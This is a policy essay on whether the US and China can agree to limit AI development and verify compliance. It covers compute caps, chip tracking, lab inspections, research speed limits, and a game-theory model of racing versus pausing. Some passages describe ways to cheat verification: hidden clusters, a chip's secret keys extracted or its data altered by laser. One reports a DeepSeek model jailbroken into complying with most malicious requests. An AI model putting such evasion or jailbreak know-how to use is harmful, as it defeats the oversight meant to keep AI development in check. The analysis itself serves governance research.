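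VOA reports that no written statement issued after the meeting includes the agreement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which draws on the official Chinese account, reports that Xi called for cooperation on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, but it doesn't mention a rule about military operations. The Chinese government may well agree with Bessent's description, but without a text, nobody can hold either president to specific wording.

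Bessent's statement is ambiguous. He said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes, but in the same sentence he said that AI should not act alone in "major" military actions. The first would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might forbid only an automated invasion or missile campaign. He also did not say what counts as involvement. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a computer's list of targets is involved, but may not be making much of a decision.

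Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, described a similar problem to VOA. He agrees with the principle, but thinks that unless governments define which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He says the People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to decide and act faster than its enemies. So the temptation to break this rule is stronger than it is for nuclear launch. An army may win a battle by removing the human from air defence or drone combat, and its opponent would have trouble proving that it had removed the human.

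The White House demands verification selectively. In September, officials doubted that they could check an AI agreement with China, but in November Bessent celebrated one, the Shenzhen understanding, that they can hardly check. The most likely explanation is that Chinese cheating would not reduce the American lead in building AI, which is also true of a ban on AI-made bioweapons. But cheating on the understanding could get Americans killed in a war, so it may be worse for the United States than it looks.

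In his proposal for the dialogue, which he drafted with OpenAI's Astra model, Bishop suggests that the two governments concentrate on risks that threaten both, that neither can fully prevent alone, and that both want to prevent even as rivals. His list starts with nuclear command and includes biological catastrophes, AI incidents and large-scale fraud. A rule against automated nuclear launch clearly meets these criteria. It is harder to say whether a speed limit on AI research does, because both countries might suffer if they lost control of a self-improving system, but each also hopes to benefit from building one first.

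Bishop also wants China's army and security ministries to take part in the talks, since civilian regulators could not deal with some of the most serious risks. Bessent and He Lifeng are as senior as he recommends, but a treasury secretary and a trade negotiator cannot settle on their own how much control a pilot should have over a drone. Soldiers from both countries would have to help turn the Shenzhen understanding into a usable rule.

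### Did the November talks take place?

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the next session to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He added that they should have no illusions about their differences. Sharing test methods would require more trust than a hotline, because an American expert who explained how to find out whether a model can help design a pathogen would also be telling Chinese experts something about what to look for. The exchange would still put no limits on the models either country could train.

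Six days later the Commerce Department issued an interim rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips and servers in other countries. Bessent's Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, so the Treasury was leading the talks on shared AI risks while also tightening the limits on China's computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Xi nevertheless received Trump with unusual warmth, and that China promised greater cooperation on AI in its account of their meeting. The threatened countermeasures could still affect the dialogue.

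In Shenzhen, Trump spoke both for and against regulation. He told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, or anything to control or stifle it. He called the technology almost completely good but said that it had some bad elements and that "we have to watch it". That same week, Fox News reported him as saying that he and Xi both wanted regulations. He had also spoken of "joint guardrails". These statements are compatible if he objects to rules made by international bodies but would accept some that he and Xi made themselves. He may also just have been speaking to different audiences. He has not said what the regulations would forbid, so an American company could not tell whether it would have to change anything.

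聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report from about 21 November, says that both governments had confirmed the next session of the dialogue for 27 November and that their teams had held several rounds of preparation, online and in person, on the agenda and participants. Public confirmation that the session took place is hard to find, as is any account of its results. The two governments may have met and kept the results private, which would be normal for talks about accidents and weaknesses in AI systems, or they may have postponed the meeting.

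If they did meet, the most useful thing they could have agreed on was a definition of a serious incident, followed by which offices would send and receive the alerts. Outsiders could then judge after the next accident whether the channel had worked. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also had to decide what to do about a trade truce due to expire in January.

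## Can the verification they ask for be done?

With serious effort, governments could probably learn within a few years to check a cap on computing power at known data centres. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be much harder to check, and no method yet rules out a hidden data centre. Most methods available today depend on human inspectors and spies. Devices that would let a country prove its compliance without exposing its secrets are still prototypes or designs.

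### Bans on particular uses

An incident hotline needs almost no inspection. Verification starts to get difficult with bans on particular uses, such as designing bioweapons with AI, because an inspector would want to know which model a data centre is running and what people are asking it to do.

Engineers have made progress on verifying which model gave an answer. Some chips have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that can produce a signed record identifying the model. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, rates these records "near-term" and estimates that companies could provide them within two to three years if a regulator required it. Cloud companies already run the necessary hardware, but Google and Amazon do not offer the records in their main AI services, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents using them.

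An inspector could also repeat the calculation. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that an inspector who knows a short list of facts about the set-up can reproduce the output of modern software down to the last bit. Otherwise, a cheat could blame a mismatch on random noise, or hide messages in that noise. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) offers a mathematical check that takes milliseconds where earlier ones took minutes. The check starts from a trained model, so it can't verify how the model was trained.

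None of these checks shows what a user is trying to do. That requires screening requests, and many AI companies already use automated filters to catch forbidden ones. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, expects that companies could easily add AI research to the list of forbidden uses, but would struggle to prove to outside inspectors that the filters cover everything. The same would be true of filters for bioweapons requests. Company filters also wouldn't cover a secret state weapons programme.

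### Caps on computing power

Chips are physical objects that use a lot of electricity, so a cap on computing power gives inspectors more that they can check. They would have to find existing chips, track new ones as factories make them, and monitor how known chips are used. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect governments to fail first at finding existing chips.

The most detailed plan for a cap comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run of more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. The ban is strict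 enough to rule out a model like DeepSeek's R1, which took about four times the limit. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Arithmetic shows why the number is so low, assuming an H100 performs about 400 trillion useful operations a second during training. For each size of hidden site, the table lists the time needed to reach the treaty's limit and what Koopmanschap and Barten say about sites of that size. The row for 16 chips extends their reasoning.

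| H100s or equivalent | Power | What an outside observer would notice | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | A cooling plant far too large for the building | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 1 month |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 9 to 10 months |
| 16 | about 0.02 MW | Nothing unusual | 5 years |

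Satellite images are reliable only for sites like the one in the top row. In one test, an automated classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their estimate rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. Even so, a site with 1,000 chips could look like a hospital from above and break the treaty in a month.

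Electricity records are of limited help in finding AI data centers, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw a steady 10 megawatts. A government could also avoid the public grid. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), and the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce that much.

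The research group Epoch AI has used sales records to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest. That would leave about a million unaccounted for, a rough upper limit on the size of a secret cluster. They think it would be difficult to hide even 100,000 chips, but they can't rule it out.

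New chips are easier to follow because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and governments could halt production if tracking failed. But they don't examine how the US and China would check each other's enforcement. American inspectors would also need access to the factories of China's own chipmakers, including SMIC.

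### Watching the chips that inspectors know about

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they have to establish what its chips are doing. IFP lists four technologies that could help:

- meters that infer the type of work from signals such as power draw;
- secure mechanisms built into the chips;
- spot checks that re-run a small sample of the work;
- AI inspectors like those *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests, with their memory wiped after each check.

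IFP considers none of them mature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 mechanisms by feasibility. The ones that companies could install soonest mostly serve ordinary monitoring and administration. Those that a treaty would need most are still in research, including on-chip meters, proofs of how a developer trained a model, and hardware off-switches.

A few teams have begun to build verification systems. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a gateway that keeps a record of all traffic entering and leaving a cluster, which both sides can trust when they check it later. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two practical projects. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is making a pilot system that records network traffic and re-runs work on a rack of Nvidia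 H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, operates a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results even when they are bad. These descriptions are the builders' own, and neither project is close to the size of a commercial data centre.

The most optimistic timetable comes from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Its *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025) concludes that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, which would include building and installing special hardware. IFP's survey a year later suggests that this effort had not yet begun.

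More efficient algorithms would weaken a cap even if inspectors could see every large site. If developers needed only a third as much computing power each year to reach the same ability, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years and fewer than 4,000 in three. By then, satellite analysts would probably miss the site that trained it. Governments could lower the cap, but they would then have to find smaller sites. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban both large training runs and research that makes frontier AI more capable.

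### A speed limit on AI research

Inspectors can check a cap by measuring how much computing a company does. To check a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, they also have to know what the computing is for. Sinha's objection to Amodei's plan was that nobody outside a data centre can see that. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that totals, such as the amount of computing behind a model or the share of chips used for training, would not be enough.

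The early stages of research also need very little equipment. Scher, who works at MIRI and co-wrote its draft treaty, cites a finding that developers worked out around half of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100s. The draft treaty would let anyone keep 16 H100s without monitoring.

People are easier to watch than small clusters, at least for now. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers at most could push the frontier forward. Inspectors could interview them, intelligence agencies could follow those most likely to break the rules, and any researcher might report a secret project. But if AI systems do all the research, a secret project may need only chips and a few loyal officials, leaving hardly anyone who could report it.

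The hidden researchers would still eventually need a big cluster to test and use what they had found, because many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one. If inspectors review the code for every large training run at monitored sites, they can look for methods that nobody has published or declared. The speed limit is therefore easier to enforce if the cap on computing power is already working. Without the cap, a country could develop new methods at one secret site and use them at another.

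Scher lists 28 ways to check limits on research. Governments could start soon with whistleblower programmes, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements from several employees of each lab. Most methods that monitor how companies use their chips need much more development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* likewise rates human sources, such as spies and whistleblowers, as highly feasible in less than a year.

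Scher bases his proposal for rewarding whistleblowers on an American programme for reporting financial fraud. It pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests asylum for informants and their families. But a Chinese engineer who exposed a secret state project would take a far greater risk than an American who reported a bank, and the United States couldn't count on anyone taking it.

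He also proposes short-notice inspections like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which no member may refuse a visit to any site. No country has ever requested such an inspection under the convention, and a right to inspect is worth less if governments are reluctant to use it.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that verification doesn't need to wait for better devices. It proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read internal messages, code and records of computer use, but not change anything. They could also question employees, investigate the largest computing jobs, limit how long AI agents work without supervision, and stop those agents from starting training runs.

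This goes much further than the embedded evaluators Amodei has offered to admit, and it would probably work well at a known lab. An inspector with that access would notice if AI systems were running most of the research. To find unknown labs, AI Frontiers proposes comparing chipmakers' sales records with the chips each country declares, then checking satellite images and electricity use. Koopmanschap and Barten's missing million chips show how much those records can leave out.

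### A pause

Each country would give up more under a complete halt than under a speed limit, but parts of a halt would be easier to check. Inspectors can see that a data centre is switched off without interpreting any code. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a shutdown as the last resort whenever monitoring leaves doubt, because an operator can cut the power to every chip in a building from one point.

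IFP fears that governments will therefore choose blunter limits than they need. It says that without better ways to tell dangerous work from harmless work, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing. Hawks who want the narrowest possible limit have a reason to support verification research even if they never expect to trust China.

Most plans for a pause would let companies keep selling the models they already have. Inspectors would still have to distinguish customers' work from research, though a ban on all large training runs would make this easier. Hidden sites would matter more under a pause than under any other limit, because the violator would keep making progress while everyone else had stopped.

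### How quickly would inspectors have to catch a cheat?

Suppose the country that complies is L months ahead and keeps advancing at speed s, while the violator advances at speed v. A speed of 1 means one month of normal progress per month. The gap shrinks by v − s each month, so the violator draws level after

L / (v − s) months.

If the complying country has a six-month lead and moves at a quarter of normal speed, a violator moving at normal speed catches up in 6 / 0.75 = 8 months. If the violator has automated its research and moves at three times normal speed, it catches up in 6 / 2.75, or about 2.2 months.

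In that time, the complying country has to notice the violation, persuade its leaders that the evidence is good and get its own labs back to work. If detection took six months and the response took two, the first violator would catch up just as the response took effect, and the second would be ahead long before the violation was detected.

The formula leaves out how hard it is to do research quickly in secret. If the violator's speed, v, is no greater than the compliant country's speed, s, the violator never catches up. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of computing power. A hidden project with a sixteenth of the usual computing power would then advance at a quarter of the usual speed, the same speed as the compliant country in this example. Inspectors might therefore succeed without finding every chip, if they kept secret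 projects small. Better algorithms or more capable AI researchers would increase v and undo some of that success.

It also leaves out copying. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a follower that gets about 81 per cent of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less to copy as it closes the gap. A follower six months behind then needs 12 months to catch up, twice as long as the simple formula predicts.

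A long agreement reduces that margin. In Gan's example both countries stop improving their models but continue to add chips, so a cheat who starts later has more computing power to use. The time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of a pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two years. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a violation would be fast enough at first but too slow a year later. This is a reason to cap the number of chips as well as their use.

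Finally, the formula counts the leader as beaten once the follower catches up. In one of Gan's cases, the follower cheats from the start of a three-year pause and overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final stage first. That would not reassure an official who feared a cyberattack during the months when China was ahead, but China's temporary lead would matter less to one who cared only about who built superintelligence first.

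Gan also finds that, under his assumptions, a 32 per cent chance of detecting cheating within 12 months is enough to deter it, because a country that is caught loses the benefits of the agreement and ends up in an ordinary race. But a country that cheated anyway would have a 68 per cent chance of escaping detection during that time.

A hawk would surely want better odds. By Gan's formula, cutting a cheat's chance of success to 10 per cent requires monitoring that finds a violation within about five months on average, compared with 31 months to just deter cheating. In his example, that much monitoring would cost each country more than it gains from the agreement. With the most monitoring either country would accept, a cheat would still succeed about half the time. Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and control, so these figures only illustrate the problem.

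The price of monitoring makes a large difference in his model. Both countries are willing to keep the agreement until about month 19 of a planned 36-month pause. If monitoring costs half as much, they keep it until about month 32, and if it costs twice as much, they never agree.

### Does AI suit arms control at all?

The sceptical case is that inspectors have nothing useful to count. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make it in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a July paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. They say that arms control relies on "count-and-cap" verification, in which inspectors count weapons and compare the total with a limit. But the same AI model, they argue, can switch from legal work to phishing to protein design within a day without changing the inventory that inspectors would check. They add that computing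 time, model weights, talent and electricity can't be inspected or capped either. According to a note at the end of the paper, Claude wrote most of the section containing this argument after a conversation with one of the two, and they edited it.

Dodge and Hochberg are right about uses, and their objection also has force against limits on research. It is much weaker against a cap on chips. They want Washington to deny China advanced chips, cloud access and even "the chips already in the wild". Officials could do that only if they knew where the chips were, which an inspector would also need to know.

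Dodge and Hochberg give evidence that officials often don't know where restricted chips are or who is using them. Singapore charged three men in February 2025 over servers with restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. Such leaks would undermine a treaty, but they also undermine the export controls that Dodge and Hochberg prefer. A treaty could at least give inspectors a right to visit Chinese sites and ask for records, although Beijing would have to honour the treaty.

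Their other objection is mostly about enforcement. They expect American courts to make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party makes sure that Chinese companies do not. They also cite the Treaty of Versailles, which Germany violated while the other parties knew and did nothing. No device can make countries act on violations they already know about, so a hawk who shares this view would gain nothing from better inspections and should not give verification as the condition for a deal.

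IFP and MIRI both accept that governments can't inspect AI the way they count missiles. IFP wants better technology so that countries can restrict only the most dangerous work. MIRI's proposal, by Scher and colleagues, would begin with crude methods, putting chips in monitored buildings and giving inspectors continuous physical access. The coalition would need fewer inspections as it developed better tamper-resistant mechanisms for the chips.

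Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it today, though new AI methods could make it less effective. They also admit that it would give up some useful AI, risk leaking secrets and create some openings for authoritarian abuse, and that the United States would give up its technological lead. So even perfect verification under this treaty would satisfy only one of the hawks' two usual conditions.

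### Would hawks let Chinese inspectors in?

China would presumably want the same access it gave the United States. Aschenbrenner, Amodei and the best-known hawks in Congress do not appear to have said publicly that they would admit Chinese inspectors to American data centres. Dan Hendrycks may be the closest to accepting this, since AI Frontiers credits him with suggesting the premise of whole-lab inspection and he already regards some Chinese spying on American labs as useful.

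AI Frontiers argues that inspections would expose little more than American companies already lose. Employees move between labs, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on internal message boards. China could also bribe or threaten an insider, or break into a company's network. This is a reasonable description of today's poor security, but Aschenbrenner and Amodei want to fix it. A Chinese inspector with permission to read everything would also learn more than a spy who had to steal documents one at a time.

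An agreement would reduce the value of some secrets, because China couldn't openly use a stolen method in a large training run while inspectors were reviewing its code. Those secrets would regain their value if the agreement collapsed. Inspectors might also learn where a data centre is easiest to sabotage. The administration is moving in the opposite direction, with a November rule that restricts Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips even in third countries.

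Methods that reveal less could make inspection easier to accept. Amodo wants the parties to choose a few narrow claims and prove them without revealing model weights or customer data. One such claim might be that a group of chips is only running existing models. IFP's AI inspectors would serve the same purpose. Each country would still have to trust equipment installed in the other's buildings. AI Frontiers acknowledges that a determined government could make forbidden work look permitted by extracting a chip's secret keys or using a laser to alter its data.

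Hawks who insist on verification must therefore choose between fairly good inspection of known labs soon, with Chinese officials inside American companies, and waiting for devices that reveal less but may take years to become trustworthy. If Amodei and Aschenbrenner are right about how fast AI is advancing, the devices could arrive too late to support the agreement.

### Who is paying for the research?

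IFP counts barely 50 people in the world working on those devices, and calls that count optimistic. It says no organisation is responsible for having the technology ready when governments need it, and wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing office, to lead a consortium with industry.

Equipment is a large part of the expense. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack more than $3 million, while an ideal test cluster might cost tens of millions. IFP suggests that AI companies lend hardware, that philanthropists fund prizes, and that the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, pay for research. In the most ambitious competition, teams would sign mock agreements about how to use their clusters and win prizes for cheating without being caught, or for proving that someone else had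 cheated.

When IFP published its report in August 2026, all of this was still a recommendation. Government money pays for the team attacking Lucid's test site, but Amodo doesn't say which government. Much of the thinking about what a treaty would need comes from nonprofits that fear superintelligence, such as MIRI and the Existential Risk Observatory, where Koopmanschap and Barten work. The hawks who demand verification have made few visible contributions, though some intelligence spending would be secret.

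IFP wants American intelligence agencies to prepare as well, because a deal might come before the devices are ready. The agencies would use satellites, intercepted communications, human sources and chip sales records to find China's large clusters and work out what the clusters are doing. A hawk could support funding this work without wanting a treaty, because the same intelligence would help expose chip smuggling.

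## Does a larger American lead bring an agreement closer?

A larger lead would make it easier for the United States to slow down on its own, but it could make China less willing to sign a limit that binds both countries. Many hawks want to secure the lead first and discuss limits afterwards. They expect American strength to persuade Beijing to negotiate. They may be right if Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI, or falling further behind, more than they resent being behind.

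### How far behind is China?

Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models six to nine months behind the best American ones. *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast episode from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that Chinese models score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. Epoch AI's average, which ChinaTalk considers the most thorough estimate, is about seven months. In August, IFP estimated about eight months, based on past trends. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said in June that the gap was six to nine months, as quoted in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Kyle Chan told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party in April that the gap was "several months or more".

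The blogger scaling01 writes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that most estimates of the gap are backward-looking. They measure how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese models are now. An official deciding whether the United States can safely slow down needs the forward-looking gap, which is how long China will take to match today's best American model. This gap has to be forecast, and it depends on China's chips, its researchers and how much AI speeds up their work.

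Estimates of the gap also fluctuate because companies release models months apart. The gap looks widest just before a Chinese release and narrowest just after it. In July, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 prompted Axios to publish *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Despite its headline, the article mainly argued that a model near the frontier that costs 40 per cent less can disrupt the market without being the best in the world.

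Epoch measures the American lead by public release dates. ChinaTalk's analyst would add about two months to it, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. The lead can also be smaller than average in some skills. ChinaTalk thinks China is closest in agentic coding, in which an AI system writes and tests software by itself. That skill is important because AI research is mostly software work.

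The lowest estimates come with less explanation. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece from April, says the lead has shrunk to two or three months but gives no method. Stanford's AI Index suggests that Chinese models have largely erased the American advantage in quality, according to Axios. A small difference in quality can still take months to close, so the index does not necessarily contradict Epoch's estimate. None of these estimates puts the American lead at a year.

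### The case for getting ahead first

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, compares two futures. In one, Washington stops chip smuggling, Chinese use of American chips in foreign data centres, and distillation. By 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. In the other, Washington leaves the loopholes open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic does not forecast the larger lead, but says it "may be possible". Anthropic also competes with the companies that the new restrictions would hurt.

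Anthropic argues that a close race is bad for safety in both countries. Companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic expects a large American lead to relieve that pressure on the American side and to give the United States more influence over safety in China.

It presents evidence that Chinese labs need such influence. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of last year. In a US government test that used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures could equally support talking to China sooner, since a careless lab is dangerous whether it is six or twenty-four months behind.

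A longer lead would also make cheating less dangerous, because inspectors would have more time to notice it. If China secretly continued at full speed while American labs kept to a quarter of full speed, China would need eight months to close a six-month lead and 32 months to close a two-year lead.

IFP wants to extend the lead for similar reasons. It estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China, and credits export controls for that advantage. The American advantage in production is larger, at 50 to 100 times. China narrows the gap by buying chips that Washington has approved for sale, smuggling others, ordering from foreign factories through front companies, and renting computing power abroad. The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand.

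IFP recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against distillation, better protection of model weights, and more electricity for American data centres. IFP thinks the chip measures could raise the American advantage in computing power well above a hundredfold and add several months to the lead. Stopping distillation might add about seven more months, according to an industry estimate. In the best case the lead would pass two years, but only if the chip measures added at least nine months.

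Some of these measures would take effect slowly. In ChinaTalk's *The Case for DUV Controls*, Saif Khan, a former official who worked on the export controls, discusses a projection that a ban on selling chipmaking tools to China could leave it making about one-hundredth as many AI chips as the United States by the mid-2030s. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, so much of the benefit could come too late. Restrictions on renting chips and on distillation could work sooner.

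IFP recommends using the existing dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures, without waiting for the American lead to grow. A hawk could follow that advice and still press for every control on IFP's list.

### Why a bigger lead might not help

A country that is comfortably ahead has less reason to accept a limit, because it expects to do well without one. Anthropic expects a continuing contest for advantage rather than a race with a finish line. That may be realistic, but it means there is no obvious moment when the lead is secure and talks about limits can begin.

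Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down. People in Washington look beyond model tests to China's engineers, electricity and data, and any of these can make the American lead seem too small. Qian thinks many of these worries are exaggerated. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks advanced chips, which electricity can't replace.

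IFP takes China's electricity more seriously than Qian does and wants Congress to respond. Both may be right, because Qian is considering a temporary slowdown and IFP is considering data centres in 2030. But an official who counts every long-term American weakness against the lead will never think it is large enough to accept an agreement.

China has its own reason to refuse. A limit that slows both countries equally could preserve the gap that existed when they signed, and Salib and his co-author, Simon Goldstein, expect Beijing to reject permanent second place. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, an opinion piece from September, adds that China is building power plants much faster than the United States. China would be accepting a limit just as that advantage began to help it.

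Mark Beall encountered a similar suspicion in Beijing, which he describes in *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (Townhall, 2026). When he told a Chinese counterpart that Washington and Moscow had needed more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build nuclear coordination, the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." One remark does not establish Chinese policy, and Beall himself believes the United States has the leverage for a deal.

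Whether the American lead is growing or shrinking could matter more to Beijing than its present size. A Chinese leader who expected China to catch up without an agreement would reject a freeze, but one who expected the gap to grow from seven months to two years might prefer to freeze it at seven.

Goldstein and Salib want to put that kind of pressure on China. They say Washington must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Tighter chip controls would be one obvious way to carry out that threat. But Beijing would only benefit from signing if Washington then withheld or lifted the controls. Amodei's plan, by contrast, keeps chip controls in place while the two governments talk.

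The order of events therefore matters. Washington could threaten to close the loopholes IFP lists, but if it closes them all before negotiating, it can only offer to reopen them. Congress might refuse, especially if it has written the controls into law. A hawk would also worry that easing the controls would help China catch up, unless the agreement limited how China could use the chips.

China could answer with threats of its own. Another exchange like the one over rare earths and the trade blacklist could leave both countries with fewer trade restrictions and no limit on AI.

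### A model of the race

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out when two rival countries would both hold back from superintelligence. The preprint, which Sinha relied on for his column in The New Indian Express, has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

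In the model, a leader and a follower each decide once whether to race or pause. A country that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A country that pauses takes no such risk but can still build superintelligence first, so "pausing" here is closer to working slowly and safely than to stopping.

The result depends on four quantities:

- Δ is the capability gap between the countries, and is 0 when they are level.
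- W is the winner's advantage. At 0 a safe loser is as well off as a safe winner, and at 1 the loser gets nothing.
- C is the cost of losing control, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. Both countries pay it, whoever caused the disaster.
- σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, and whether anyone can. When it is high, a lead counts for less.

If both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

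P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

A country that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ). Its payoff is 1 for a safe win, 1 − W for a safe loss and −C for a catastrophe.

For example, suppose the loser gets nothing (W = 1), uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1) and a loss of control is 3.5 times as bad as a safe win is good (C = 3.5). The formula then gives these average payoffs, with the leader's before the slash:

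| Leader | Follower | Small lead (Δ = 0.1) | Larger lead (Δ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.73 / 0.27 | 0.95 / 0.05 |
| Pauses | Races | 0.05 / 0.20 | 0.72 / 0.06 |
| Races | Pauses | 0.30 / −0.41 | 0.32 / −0.51 |
| Races | Races | 0.10 / −0.30 | 0.28 / −0.48 |

With the small lead, a follower that races while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 27 to 62 per cent. But the risk of catastrophe reduces the average value of a win from 1 to 0.325. Racing is therefore worth 0.20 to the follower, while pausing is worth 0.27. Each country prefers to do what it expects the other to do, whether that is pausing or racing.

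With the larger lead, the leader does better by pausing, whether the follower pauses or races. The follower would get only 0.05 if it paused too and 0.06 if it raced, so it races. The difference is tiny, but the follower has so little chance of winning safely that it gains almost nothing from restraint.

Roussel and colleagues name four possible outcomes:

- **Safe Harmony:** both countries pause.
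- **Trust:** both pause if each trusts the other to do so, and otherwise both race. The small lead produces this outcome.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the follower races, as with the larger lead.
- **Preemption:** both race.

For a joint pause to be stable, C must be at least

W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)) × P − 1

where s is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, here 0.85. This is the follower's threshold, and the leader's is lower. In the example it is 1.6 when the countries are level, 2.8 with the small lead and 3.9 with the larger one. As long as winning brings some advantage, the threshold rises with the lead, so a follower that is further behind must fear disaster more before it will pause.

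The model also gives the lead-first argument some support. If C is 4 instead of 3.5, pausing still requires trust when the lead is small, but the larger lead produces Safe Harmony. The leader pauses without assurance, and the follower is just frightened enough to pause too.

The results also depend on the model's other assumptions. If a safe loser kept 30 per cent of the value of winning (W = 0.7), both countries would pause even with the larger lead and C at 3.5. Doubling σ has the same effect. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both hoped that sharing the benefits of AI would win over rivals. In the model, such an offer would work by lowering W, if China believed it. Trump has claimed that whoever wins AI wins, which, as Sinha points out, puts W at its maximum. The Cipher Brief takes nearly the opposite view, that no single threshold in AI brings a decisive advantage.

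The results also depend on the 15 per cent risk. Roussel and colleagues chose that figure themselves after looking at surveys with a wide range of answers, though Sinha calls it a survey median. At a 5 per cent risk, the follower's threshold with the larger lead would be 6.5 instead of 3.9, because a safer race is more tempting.

Roussel and colleagues assume that both countries consider losing control equally bad. If Chinese officials thought it less bad than American officials did, China might race where the model predicts a joint pause. The model also leaves out inspections, penalties and copying, and it ends as soon as one country wins, although the loser might still build a dangerous system.

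The preprint suggests that uncertainty about who is ahead, and by how much, would make a joint pause more feasible. If so, a hawk who insists that both governments first recognise a secure American lead could be making an agreement harder to reach.

### Slowing down without China

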